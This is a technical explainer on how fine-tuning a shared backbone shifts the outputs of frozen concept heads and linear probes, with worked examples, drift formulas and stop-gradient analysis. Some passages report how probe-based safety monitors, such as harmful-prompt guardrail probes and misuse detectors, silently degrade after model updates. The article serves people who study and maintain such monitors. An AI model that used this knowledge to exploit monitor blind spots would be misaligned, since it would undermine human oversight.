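# Semantic drift of frozen concept heads when the shared backbone is fine-tuned

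## Concept heads, shared backbones and what freezing a head fixes

A concept head is a small trained readout on a large neural network, called the *backbone*. It turns the network's intermediate values, or *activations*, into a score for one named concept, such as "bone spur present" for an x-ray, "red wing" for a photograph of a bird, or "personal data present" for a message. One backbone can serve many heads at once. Engineers often freeze a head once it works, which means they stop changing its weights, but they are less likely to freeze the backbone. If they train the backbone further, the head applies the same weights to activations that may no longer represent the same things. The meaning of the head's output can then change while its name stays the same, which is called *semantic drift*.

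Suppose a retailer runs an assistant on a general-purpose language model and wants to keep customers' addresses and card numbers out of its logs. Its engineers collect a few thousand messages, label each one as containing personal data or not, and train a head on the model's activations to predict the label. Once the head works, they freeze it, name its output "personal data present", and send every message that scores above a threshold to a redaction step. Other heads on the same backbone flag angry customers and threats of legal action. Some months later, another team fine-tunes the model on customer-support transcripts to improve its replies, but leaves the heads unchanged. The "personal data present" head may or may not still detect personal data, and the engineers would have to test it to find out.

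The retailer is invented, but detectors like this exist. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the companies' own account, describes detectors for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a shopping group. The detectors read a "sidecar", a small language model that runs beside the one that answers the customer. Rakuten can therefore retrain the answering model without affecting the detectors, but it has to run a second network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's detectors for cyber misuse, which read the activations of the model that serves the user. This takes less computation because the model has to produce those activations anyway, but any update to the model also affects the detectors.

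### The score

The usual concept head is linear. For an input x it computes

s(x) = w·f(x) + b

where f(x) is the backbone's activation for that input, a list of numbers (often several thousand of them), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the offset. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the score as a measure of how far an activation lies along it. Training adjusts w and b until high scores go with the examples that people labelled as having the concept.

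A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, producing one list of numbers per token at every layer. "The activation" therefore depends on which layer is chosen and how the tokens are handled. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a study of frozen heads on two language models, reads the last token of the prompt. The linear version that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the score over all tokens.

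Freezing a head fixes w and b but not f, so the same message can get a different score after fine-tuning, even though the same activation always gets the same score. In a simplified example, the activation has two numbers, w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and the threshold is zero. A customer writes "I've moved to 12 Elm Road", and the backbone turns this into (1.2, 0.3). The score is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, so the message is sent for redaction. After fine-tuning, the backbone turns the same sentence into (0.4, 0.9). With the same w and b, the score is now 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the address is logged unredacted.

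### Concept bottleneck models

In the retailer's system, the head monitors the model without affecting its predictions. In other designs, the model's prediction depends on the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this older idea its standard modern form, in which the network first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. They built such models for two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays, labelled by grade of arthritis, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts.

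Since the label depends on the input only through the concept scores, a person can revise the label by correcting those scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a smudge on the film can overwrite that score and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale of 0 to 3.

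They compared three ways of training the two halves. *Independent* training keeps them apart: the concept half learns to match the human concept labels, the label half learns from those same human labels, and the halves meet only when the model goes to work. *Sequential* training fits the concept half in the same way, and then fits the label half to the scores that the concept half really produces, mistakes included. *Joint* training fits everything at once, on the sum

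label loss + λ × concept loss

where the label loss is the penalty for wrong final answers, the concept loss is the penalty for disagreement between concept scores and concept labels, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; as it grows without limit the model approaches the sequential one. Only under joint training does the final task pull on the backbone.

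That pull improves accuracy. On the birds, the independent and sequential models got about 24% of species wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. But when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, the joint model's scores matched the clinical concepts so loosely that replacing them with the true values made its grades slightly worse. A concept loss that is too weak can therefore leave units that don't match their clinical names after the first round of training, even without a frozen head or a later update.

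### Why designers add a side channel

A strict bottleneck can be no better than its list of concepts, and Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that people can seldom list everything a task needs. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of a shorter list on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. A strict bottleneck with 85 concepts identified the animal correctly 92.3% of the time, about as often as an unconstrained network, but with nine concepts its accuracy fell to 68.2%. Better concept heads would have helped only a little, since a linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts reached only 76.2%.

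Designers respond by adding a *side channel*, a path from backbone to output that does not pass through the named concepts. Marcou and colleagues added 20 unnamed units beside the nine concepts, and accuracy rose back to 91.8%. Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that some researchers also blame a bottleneck that is too small for *leakage*, in which concept scores carry task information beyond the concept itself. They hope that extra units will carry that information instead. Large models such as Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also have one channel for named concepts and another for whatever those concepts miss.

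Koh and colleagues had already seen that the side channel may contain its own representation of "bone spur", in which case overwriting the named score no longer determines how the model treats bone spurs.

### Probes and concept heads

A *linear probe* has the same formula as a linear concept head but is trained differently. A researcher takes a finished model that was not trained on the concept, collects its activations for labelled examples, and fits w and b without changing the backbone.

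Running a probe on a language model therefore doesn't change the model's reply, whereas the x-ray grade changes when the concept scores change. This limits what a probe's success can prove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, explains that high accuracy means the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it, and it may be left over from an earlier processing step.

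A concept is also easier to predict from a backbone that was trained on it. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier. The probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, while the concept scores of a bottleneck model got 3% wrong.

The retailer's personal-data head is a probe by this distinction, because the reply does not depend on its score, although the redaction step does. Much of the direct evidence on frozen heads comes from such probes. It carries over to concept bottleneck models insofar as the same formula applies, with w fixed and the score changing as f changes. The inference is weaker where the output depends on the score, because further training on the task then acts directly on that score and may preserve it or adapt it to another use.

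### How a backbone changes after its heads are finished

Developers can change a working model in several ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues its training on examples of the desired output, such as the retailer's support transcripts. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B. A layer with input X then computes WX + αBAX instead of WX, where α is a scaling factor; *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) gives the formula in this form. *Reinforcement learning* grades the model's answers and makes the well-graded ones more likely. *Distillation* trains one model to match the outputs of another, its teacher. *Quantization* rounds the weights to store them with fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, without any training.

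LoRA freezes W but still changes f, so the common claim that it keeps the base model frozen is misleading. The extra term BAX changes what the later layers receive, so a head that reads one of them gets a new f(x). The small number of trained weights doesn't determine how large the change is. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W, but how far those weights move depends on the training signal.

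Duan asks whether a head trained on the activations of a model M stays accurate on those of an updated model M′. The two models have the same architecture, so layer 12 of M corresponds to layer 12 of M′. Duan's updates include LoRA adapters, the same adapters merged into the weights, an adapter trained on top of a quantized model (QLoRA), and several kinds of quantization alone. Duan tests four heads, one of which detects personal data. Distillation can fall outside this setup because the new model may be smaller. If its activation vectors are shorter, the old w does not fit them, and engineers discover the mismatch immediately.

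### What a score means, and how to measure agreement

"Meaning" here covers which inputs raise the score, how well the score agrees with human labels, and whether the model's output depends on the score. It does not require a network to understand the words "personal data".

A head can agree with its labels without responding only to the concept they name. If customers who gave an address in the retailer's training messages nearly always wrote in the style of a letter, a head could respond to "Dear Sir or Madam" as well as to addresses. It would still agree with the labels almost perfectly as long as the two occurred together. Koh and colleagues use accuracy on *held-out* examples, which are not used in training, to estimate how well a concept score matches the concept. They warn that a model that has learned a spurious cue can still do well if the held-out set is skewed.

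Agreement with labels also does not show that the output depends on the score. In a variant of their model with 500 unnamed units and no extra training penalty, Marcou and colleagues replaced more and more of the predicted bird attributes with the true ones. Task accuracy hardly changed, although the concept scores were about as accurate as in the variants where it did change. Debot and Marra test this dependence by replacing the side channel's content with something unrelated to the input and measuring the share of predictions that stay the same. That share was low in models trained only for accuracy, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient.

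For agreement with labels the most common measure in this field is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Take five messages to the retailer:

| Message | Personal data? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Ana Ruiz, 12 Elm Road, please resend my order" | yes | 2.1 |
| "How many digits does a card number have?" | no | 0.9 |
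| "You can ring me on my mobile, 555 0142" | yes | 0.4 |
| "The kettle I bought leaks" | no | −0.3 |
| "When do you open on Sunday?" | no | −1.2 |

Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. Ana Ruiz's message scores above all three negatives. The message with the mobile number scores above the negatives about the kettle and the opening hours but below the question about card numbers. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means every positive scores above every negative, and random scores would average 0.5. The concept scores in Marcou and colleagues' animal models reach about 0.99.

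AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the AUC at 5/6, but with the threshold still at zero, the complaint about the kettle now goes to redaction too.

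## How fine-tuning the backbone changes a frozen head's output

The message "I've moved to 12 Elm Road" dropped from a score of 1.6 to −0.6 because fine-tuning moved its activation from (1.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.9). Subtracting the old score from the new one cancels the offset b and gives a general rule:

change in s(x) = w·(f_new(x) − f_old(x))

In the example the activation moved by (−0.8, 0.6). With w = (2, −1), the score changed by −1.6 − 0.6 = −2.2.

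Only movement along w affects the score. If fine-tuning had moved the activation to (1.7, 1.3) instead, the activation would have moved slightly farther, but at right angles to w, and the score would still be 1.6. An activation with 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w, so a backbone can change a lot without changing a given head's score.

A frozen head can also misclassify a message whose activation has barely changed direction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and found that they stayed highly aligned even after substantial training. But an activation of length 100 that turns by eight degrees moves about 14 units, even though its cosine similarity to the original is still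 0.99. If messages with and without personal data lie five units apart along w, and enough of the movement is along w, a message can end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

### One training step on a linear backbone

The direction in which activations move depends on the new task. The simplest model of this has a backbone with a single layer, f(x) = Bx, where x is the input as a list of numbers and B is a matrix of weights. A *task head* v turns the activation into the model's answer, v·Bx. Suppose that the retailer's second team wants the model to predict how urgently each message needs a reply, and that they train B while v stays fixed. For training messages x_i with known urgencies y_i, they minimise half the squared error:

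loss = ½ Σ r_i², where r_i = v·Bx_i − y_i

The *residual* r_i is negative when the model underestimates the urgency of message i.

The effect of one training step on the personal-data score takes four lines to derive:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to B is Σ r_i v x_iᵀ, where v x_iᵀ is the matrix of all products of a number in v and a number in x_i.
2. Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times this gradient, so B_new = B − η Σ r_i v x_iᵀ.
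3. For any message x, whether or not it was in the training data, the activation therefore moves by −η v Σ r_i (x_i·x).
4. Taking the dot product with w gives the change in the concept score:

change in s(x) = −η (w·v) Σ r_i (x_i·x)

The first factor, w·v, is the overlap between the concept head and the task head. The second is a sum over the training messages, and each message contributes in proportion to its residual and its similarity to x.

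With η = 0.1, an overlap w·v of 0.6, and one training message with a residual of −2 and a similarity of 1.5 to x, the personal-data score of x changes by −0.1 × 0.6 × (−2 × 1.5) = +0.18. The score rises because the model had underestimated the urgency of a similar message and the two heads overlap, even though the content of x is unchanged. If the overlap were 0, the score would not change. It would also stay the same if the training data contained a second message with a residual of +1 and a similarity of 3 to x, since −2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 0.

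### From one step to a whole fine-tuning run

In this model every activation moves only along v, so a concept head at right angles to v keeps its scores however long the training lasts. For any other head, the drift accumulates until the model fits the new task. Suppose v has length 1 and the dot product of the training message with itself is 2. Each step then removes a fifth of the remaining residual. The score of x rises by 0.18, then by 0.144, and so on, towards a total of 0.9, which would be enough to send a message with a score of −0.5 to redaction.

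A longer task head doesn't mean more drift overall, although the one-step formula may suggest it. If v doubles in length and the starting residual stays the same, the first step raises the score by 0.36 but removes four fifths of the residual, so the total increase is only 0.45. Similarly, Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that scaling up the task head's weights before fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small language model, almost always made the activations move less.

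Most models have more than one output. Each output contributes its own v, and the activations can move in any combination of those directions. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, usually far more than the number of dimensions in an activation, so a concept head is very unlikely to be at right angles to all of these directions. If anything protects the head, it is that a particular fine-tuning set gives large residuals on only some outputs.

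### Inputs like and unlike the fine-tuning data

Because of the similarity factor, fine-tuning affects some inputs more than others. If x is at right angles to every training input, all the products x_i·x are zero and its activation does not change. More generally, the change depends only on the part of x that lies in the *span* of the training inputs, which is the part that can be built by scaling and adding them.

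Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, built a theory on this unevenness, which they call *feature distortion*. They use the same linear backbone but also train v, and they omit the ½ in the loss, which doubles the gradient. They study how well the fine-tuned model performs the new task on inputs unlike its training data. Fine-tuning changes the activations inside the span and leaves those outside it unchanged, but the same task head is applied to both. If v starts at random, it must change a lot to work on the unchanged activations. In this model, a large change in v goes with a large change in the activations inside the span, and a head that fits one group then gives wrong outputs on the other. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the original activations were good enough and the test inputs extend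 well beyond the span, the error on such inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training.

Their experiments on image classifiers mostly agree with the theory. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the task head. On new images from the training distribution, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On ten sets of images from other distributions, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Stopping earlier did not fix this. Even when they used images from the other distributions to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. Fine-tuning did better on the two sets that closely copied the training distribution, and also on an animal dataset when they started from a backbone with poorer features, as the theory allows.

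A frozen concept head fits the old activations, so, unlike a new task head, it should be most reliable on inputs that differ from the fine-tuning data and least reliable on inputs that resemble it. If the retailer fine-tunes on complaints about deliveries, the head's score for a complaint that contains an address may change a lot, while its score for a question about a passport number hardly changes. Those complaints may also be the messages that the updated assistant receives most often.

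In deep networks the contrast is much weaker than in the linear model. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to recognise bears and other animals. Its training pictures of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and its test pictures showed brown bears and polar bears. Activations moved by 0.0188 on average for the kinds of animal in the training set and by 0.0167 for the new kinds. As predicted, the shift was smaller for the new kinds, but only by about 11%. Pictures of different bears have much in common, so the theory's extreme case, in which inputs are at right angles to the training data, barely applies to them. The retailer should therefore not assume that a concept head is safe on every message that isn't about deliveries.

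### Training the task head as well

With v fixed, the overlap w·v is the same at every step. When v trains too, it changes by −η Σ r_i Bx_i, so the overlap changes by

−η Σ r_i (w·Bx_i)

The term in brackets is the concept score of training message i without the offset. Suppose the overlap starts at zero and the model underestimates by 2 the urgency of a message whose concept score without the offset is 0.5. After one step with η = 0.1, the overlap is 0.1. If the residual is still close to −2 at the next step, the concept score of a message with similarity 1.5 rises by about 0.03. The scores of a concept head that starts at right angles to the task head can therefore still drift if the concept helps predict the task head's errors.

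Since every term contains a residual, training the task head first should reduce the movement. Kumar and colleagues recommend this order (linear probing, then fine-tuning). In their animal experiment, it cut the movement of the activations to less than a tenth and gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of test set. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves, for a two-layer linear model, that the activations move less the longer the task head trains alone. It also describes how, when the activations move very little, those of different classes still overlap and the classifier does worse. Learning the task can therefore require some of the movement that disturbs a frozen head.

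More recent work casts doubt on how far probing first and then fine-tuning protects what the backbone already represents. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) tested this order in small nonlinear networks by refitting the output weights after fine-tuning and measuring the error on the original task. Probing first distorted the original features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The two results are compatible because Kumar and colleagues measured how far activations moved, whereas the later work measured what a refitted readout could still recover from them. The distance activations move does not determine how much information they lose.

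### What changes in deep networks

In the linear backbone, each activation number has its own row of weights in B, so a step that pushes activations along v moves nothing else. In a deep network, a weight in an early layer influences many activation numbers in later layers, so all of them can move when training adjusts that weight to improve the task.

The *neural tangent kernel*, a standard tool for analysing training, describes this effect. It approximates the network by how its outputs respond to very small changes in its weights. Tomihari and Sato use it to derive how activations change in fine-tuning, and multiplying their result by w gives the deep counterpart of the drift formula:

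change in s(x) ≈ η Σ wᵀ K(x, x_i) Vᵀ δ_i

Each row of V is the task head for one output. The vector δ_i is the correct answer for example i minus the model's predicted probabilities, so it corresponds to −r_i. K(x, x_i) is a square matrix with one row and one column for each component of the activation vector. Each entry gives the effect on one component of the activation for x when training pushes a component of the activation for x_i. For the one-layer linear backbone, K is x_i·x times the identity matrix, and the expression reduces to the earlier formula.

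Overlap and similarity are no longer separate factors. Suppose w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which are at right angles, and K has 1.5 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Then wᵀKv is 0.4, and a step with η = 0.1 and δ = 2 changes the score by 0.08, where the linear formula predicts no change. K varies with the pair of messages, and so does the effective overlap. A head is therefore not guaranteed to be stable just because w and v are at right angles.

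Tomihari and Sato also prove that, for a linear backbone, the part of the kernel that comes from backbone changes is, with high probability, nearly the same under low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as under full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor. In RoBERTa-base, the two kernels had similar shapes. On this analysis, LoRA changes the speed of the drift more than its direction.

The formula explains which heads are exposed to drift and why, but it does not reliably predict a head's score after thousands of training steps. It uses the value of K at the start of training, and Tomihari and Sato consider only one pass of gradient descent. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) explains that K stays nearly constant in very wide networks with very small learning rates but can change during training in other networks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*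 (2026) points out that earlier studies assumed fine-tuning stays close to this kind of approximation without measuring how close. Some evidence does support the approximation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland (2024), who found that the relative influence of one training example on others stays roughly stable when language models are fine-tuned.

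The effective overlap changes over time in real language models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured something close to it at 19 points in the original training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used linear probes to find the directions that encode each of twelve linguistic concepts, such as part of speech. They then computed how much of the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations fell in those directions. They compared this share with the share for a random set of directions and subtracted the result for a control probe with random labels.

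After the first 32 training steps, about 90% of Wang and colleagues' measurements in the larger model were above zero, so the loss was usually more sensitive to concept directions than expected from the control. The measure peaked early and then declined for part of speech, but rose again late in training for the frequency of single words. Wang and colleagues refitted the probes at each point and did not study fine-tuning, so they did not measure the drift of a frozen head. But their result makes it hard to assume that the overlap measured before an update will stay the same.

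Duan found mixed results when fine-tuning trained the model on a head's own concept. Training a model to rewrite text without personal data did the most harm to the personal-data head, but safety training left a refusal head fairly stable. The formula suggests a possible explanation, though Duan did not test it. If safety training raises the scores of prompts the model should refuse and lowers the others, the head's scores change but the two groups end up further apart, so the AUC does not fall.

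### Five forms of change

The same formula can produce different failures, depending on which inputs move and by how much. The table shows invented scores for the retailer's five messages, with the threshold at zero. Only the first and third messages contain personal data.

| Message | Before | Misalignment or loss | Offset shift | Added meaning | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz's name and address | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
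| How many digits in a card number? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Customer's mobile number | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The kettle leaks | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday opening hours | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| **AUC** | **0.83** | **0.50** | **0.83** | **0.67** | **0.83** |

In **misalignment**, the backbone still separates messages with personal data from the rest, but along a different direction from w. The purest case is a rotation of all activations. A 90-degree rotation moves the activation (1.2, 0.3) to (−0.3, 1.2), so the frozen head with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5 now gives −2.3 instead of 1.6. Rotating w the same way, to (1, 2), would restore this score and every other old score. The rotation leaves the distances between messages unchanged, so a method that compares only those distances would not detect the misalignment.

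*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) found that rotating or reflecting a network's activations can change the model's behaviour, even though all distances between the activations stay the same. The weights of the later layers, like those of a frozen head, are fitted to activations in a certain orientation. For frozen heads, the best evidence that misalignment is common comes from Duan, who refitted heads on the updated activations in 42 cases. The refitted heads recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so in most of those cases the activations still contained the information, but the frozen head was using the wrong direction.

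In an **offset shift**, all scores move up or down by about the same amount. In the table, they fall by 0.6, their order stays the same, and the customer's mobile number goes into the logs. The drift formula produces this shift when the inputs have a large component in common. If x is similar to the training messages mainly because all messages to the retailer are similar, then Σ r_i (x_i·x) is nearly the same for every x. If three messages had similarities of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 in the earlier one-step example, their scores would rise by 0.168, 0.18 and 0.192.

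Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts close to this form in publicly released language models. They trained linear heads to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with its successor. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no AUC in their 18 main comparisons changed by more than 0.0058. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the head instead missed more harmful prompts. The share it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. That release changed the model's configuration as well as its weights, so further training may not be the only cause.

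However, a uniform shift is a simplification. Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread of the harmless prompts' scores to account for most of the changes in the false-positive rate. If the scores spread out, some can cross the threshold even when the mean stays the same.

The head can acquire an **added meaning**, so that it still responds to personal data but also responds to something else. In the table, the score of the kettle complaint rises from −0.3 to 1.4, which sends the complaint to redaction. In the linear model, the score is (Bᵀw)·x + b, where Bᵀw weights the input directly. A training step changes that weighting by −η (w·v) Σ r_i x_i, which adds a mixture of fine-tuning messages to the pattern the head detects. If the model has underestimated the urgency of complaints and w·v is positive, this mixture resembles a complaint.

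The AUC falls to 0.67 here only because the test messages include a complaint without personal data, the kettle message. Without that message, the AUC would be 0.75 both before and after the update. If every complaint in the test set also contained an address, the extra response would raise the scores of true positives, and the head would seem to have improved.

**Loss of the information.** Fine-tuning can also make the backbone represent messages with personal data the same way as messages without it. If two messages get exactly the same activation, no head can distinguish them, even after retraining. The loss is more often partial. For example, the backbone may still distinguish full addresses but no longer separate phone numbers from order numbers. Misalignment and loss share a column in the table because the frozen head's scores can't be used to distinguish them. An engineer can distinguish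 them by refitting the head, which would do well after misalignment and badly after loss.

Even a poor refit does not prove that the information is gone, because it may survive at another layer or in a form that a linear head cannot read. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on sequences from an artificial grammar with some of its rules deleted. It then fits probes at the input and after every layer, on sequences that use only the remaining rules, and tests whether they can still identify the symbol behind a deleted rule. It reports the best probe's result, so an intact representation anywhere in the network would show up. If the best probe failed, the model might still represent the deleted rules in a new way. The study distinguishes this slow drift of representations from a faster suppression of behaviour, in which a model stops producing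 something before it has lost the information.

**Disuse.** The score remains accurate, but the model's output barely depends on it anymore. Suppose the retailer also uses the personal-data score when the assistant writes a reply, so that it avoids repeating a card number. The reply stage computes a level of caution as 0.8·s(x) + u(x), where u(x) comes from a side channel. During fine-tuning, the weight on the score shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05, and the reply stage comes to rely mostly on u(x). Before fine-tuning, correcting a score from 2 to 0 lowered the caution by 1.6. Afterwards, the same correction lowers it by only 0.1, although the head detects personal data as well as before.

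When the head only monitors the model, the corresponding change is in how the model uses the information. The assistant may start to repeat card numbers while its activations still show clearly that the message contains one. Refitting the head cannot detect this change, because the old head still works. Detecting it requires changing the score, or removing the concept's direction from the activations, and checking whether the output changes. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find a concept's direction, removed it, and measured how the model's performance changed.

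## What a stop-gradient blocks and what it leaves open

Fine-tuning changes a frozen head's output because a training signal reaches the backbone, so engineers can try to block that signal. They usually use a *stop-gradient*, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. If sg denotes the operation, sg(1.6) equals 1.6 and its derivative is 0. A stop-gradient therefore has no effect on the scores when the model runs, but its placement determines which weights a loss can change during training.

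A stop-gradient can go between the backbone and the concept head, or between the head's score and the rest of the model. Both placements are easy to confuse with freezing the head's weights, which has different effects from either.

### Three measures and the weights they protect

In the retailer's reply stage, the caution is 0.8·s(x) + u(x), where u(x) comes from a side channel. Training can use a concept loss, which compares s(x) with the concept labels, and a task loss, which compares the caution with the desired level.

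A stop-gradient *before the head* makes the score s(x) = w·sg(f(x)) + b. The concept loss can still train w and b but can't change the backbone, so the head becomes a linear probe trained alongside the backbone. The task loss can't reach the backbone through the score either. It can still change w and b if they aren't frozen, which may make the score better at predicting caution and worse at detecting personal data.

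A stop-gradient *after the score* changes the formula for caution to 0.8·sg(s(x)) + u(x). The task loss can still adjust the weight 0.8, but its gradient can't reach w, b or the backbone through the score. The concept loss still trains both the head and the backbone.

*Freezing the head* keeps w and b constant but lets gradients pass through to the activation. If a loss L depends on the score s, then by the chain rule its gradient with respect to the activation is (dL/ds)·w, which uses the value of w but doesn't require w to change. For example, if w = (2, −1) and dL/ds = −0.5, the gradient is (−1, 0.5). Gradient descent moves the activation in the opposite direction, (1, −0.5), which raises the score.

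The table lists the weights that each loss can change. It leaves out the task head, which the task loss trains in every case.

| Measure | Concept loss | Task loss through the score | Task loss through another path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | concept head and backbone | concept head and backbone | backbone |
| Stop-gradient before the head | concept head | concept head | backbone |
| Stop-gradient after the score | concept head and backbone | neither | backbone |
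| Frozen head weights | backbone | backbone | backbone |

Engineers can combine these measures by placing a stop-gradient in front of a frozen head. The head's weights then stay fixed and no gradient passes through it to the backbone, which leaves only the path in the last column open.

A stop-gradient can also block the gradient from one loss and let the others through. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with a penalty on the entropy of the concepts, a measure of how uncertain they are. The penalty trains the layers that predict concepts and labels but not the image backbone below them, while the ordinary concept and label losses train the whole network. According to the paper, keeping the penalty out of the backbone greatly improved concept and label prediction. A model's description is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which loss the stop-gradient blocks.

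### The path around the score

None of the three measures stops a task loss from reaching the backbone through a side channel or an ordinary output head. The clearest example is the retailer's original personal-data head, which only monitors messages. Its weights are frozen, and no loss in the support-transcript training uses its score. No gradient passes through the head, so a stop-gradient on either side of it would change nothing. The loss on the assistant's replies still trains the backbone through the language model's output head, which changes f(x).

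When the score does feed into the output, a stop-gradient can reduce the drift without preventing it. Suppose that the side channel in the reply stage is linear, u(x) = v·f(x), and that r is the caution minus its desired level. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to the activation is

r(0.8w + v)

The 0.8w term of the gradient passes through the score, and the v term passes through the side channel. A stop-gradient before or after the head removes the 0.8w term but leaves the v term, whereas freezing the head removes neither.

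For w = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.6), the overlap in the drift formula is w·v = 0.6 with a stop-gradient and 0.8(w·w) + w·v = 4.6 without one. If the step size is 0.1, the residual is −2 and the similarity is 1.5, the first training step raises the personal-data score by 0.18 with the stop-gradient and by 1.38 without it.

The stop-gradient reduces drift proportionally less over a whole training run than in the first step, because the model takes more steps to fit the task with it. If the training message has a dot product of 2 with itself, and w, v and the weight 0.8 stay fixed, the score eventually rises by 0.75 with the stop-gradient and by about 1.41 without it. In this example, the stop-gradient cuts the drift by almost nine tenths in the first step but only by roughly half over the whole run.

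Large concept models can have the same structure. Madsen and colleagues insert the concept module of Steerling-8B just before the output head, so each output score is exactly the sum of a contribution from the concepts and one from the rest of the representation. Blocking the gradient through one part of a sum doesn't weaken the gradient through the other. Madsen and colleagues find that larger models route more of their predictions through the concepts, but the gradient of the task loss can still reach the backbone through the rest of the representation, even if its contribution is small.

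A side channel can endanger a concept head if it branches off from the shared backbone, because training it then changes the backbone that the head reads. Debot and Marra describe models in which the side channel supplies an embedding (a list of unnamed numbers) or a mask that selects one of several options, both predicted from the input. If a separate network makes that prediction, training the side channel does not change the backbone. Branching off early gives only partial protection. For example, when the side channel leaves the backbone at layer 6 and the concept head reads layer 12, the task loss can't change layers 7 to 12 through that channel, but it can still change the first six layers, and layer 12's activations depend on their output.

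Engineers could block this path too by putting a stop-gradient at the entrance to the side channel and to every other output head. No task loss would then train the backbone, so they might as well freeze it. *TRACE* (2026), a concept bottleneck model that uses 3D scans to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment, first trains its image backbone together with the concept and task heads. It then freezes the backbone from epoch 50 onwards to prevent the shared representation from drifting late in training.

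### When the meaning is safe

The task head of a strict bottleneck takes only the concept scores as input, so a stop-gradient after them prevents the task loss from updating any backbone weight. If no other loss trains the backbone or the concept heads, s(x) stays the same for every input, however long the task head trains. This rules out misalignment, offset shifts, added meanings and loss of information, but not disuse, because the task head can still learn to give a concept almost no weight.

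A stop-gradient blocks only changes that gradients cause. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale activations using running averages of the data. In training mode, these averages update whenever images pass through the network, even if no gradient flows back. To keep the scores exactly the same, engineers must also freeze the averages.

Sequential training, which Koh and colleagues compared with joint training, achieves the same separation by training the two halves one after the other. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) goes further with *concept-only* training. It trains a bird model's backbone and concept layers on the concept loss alone and never updates the species classifier, whose own predictions stay at chance level. To measure task accuracy, it fits a separate linear classifier to the saved concept scores. In this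 setup, "frozen head" would mean the species classifier, while the concept layers keep training.

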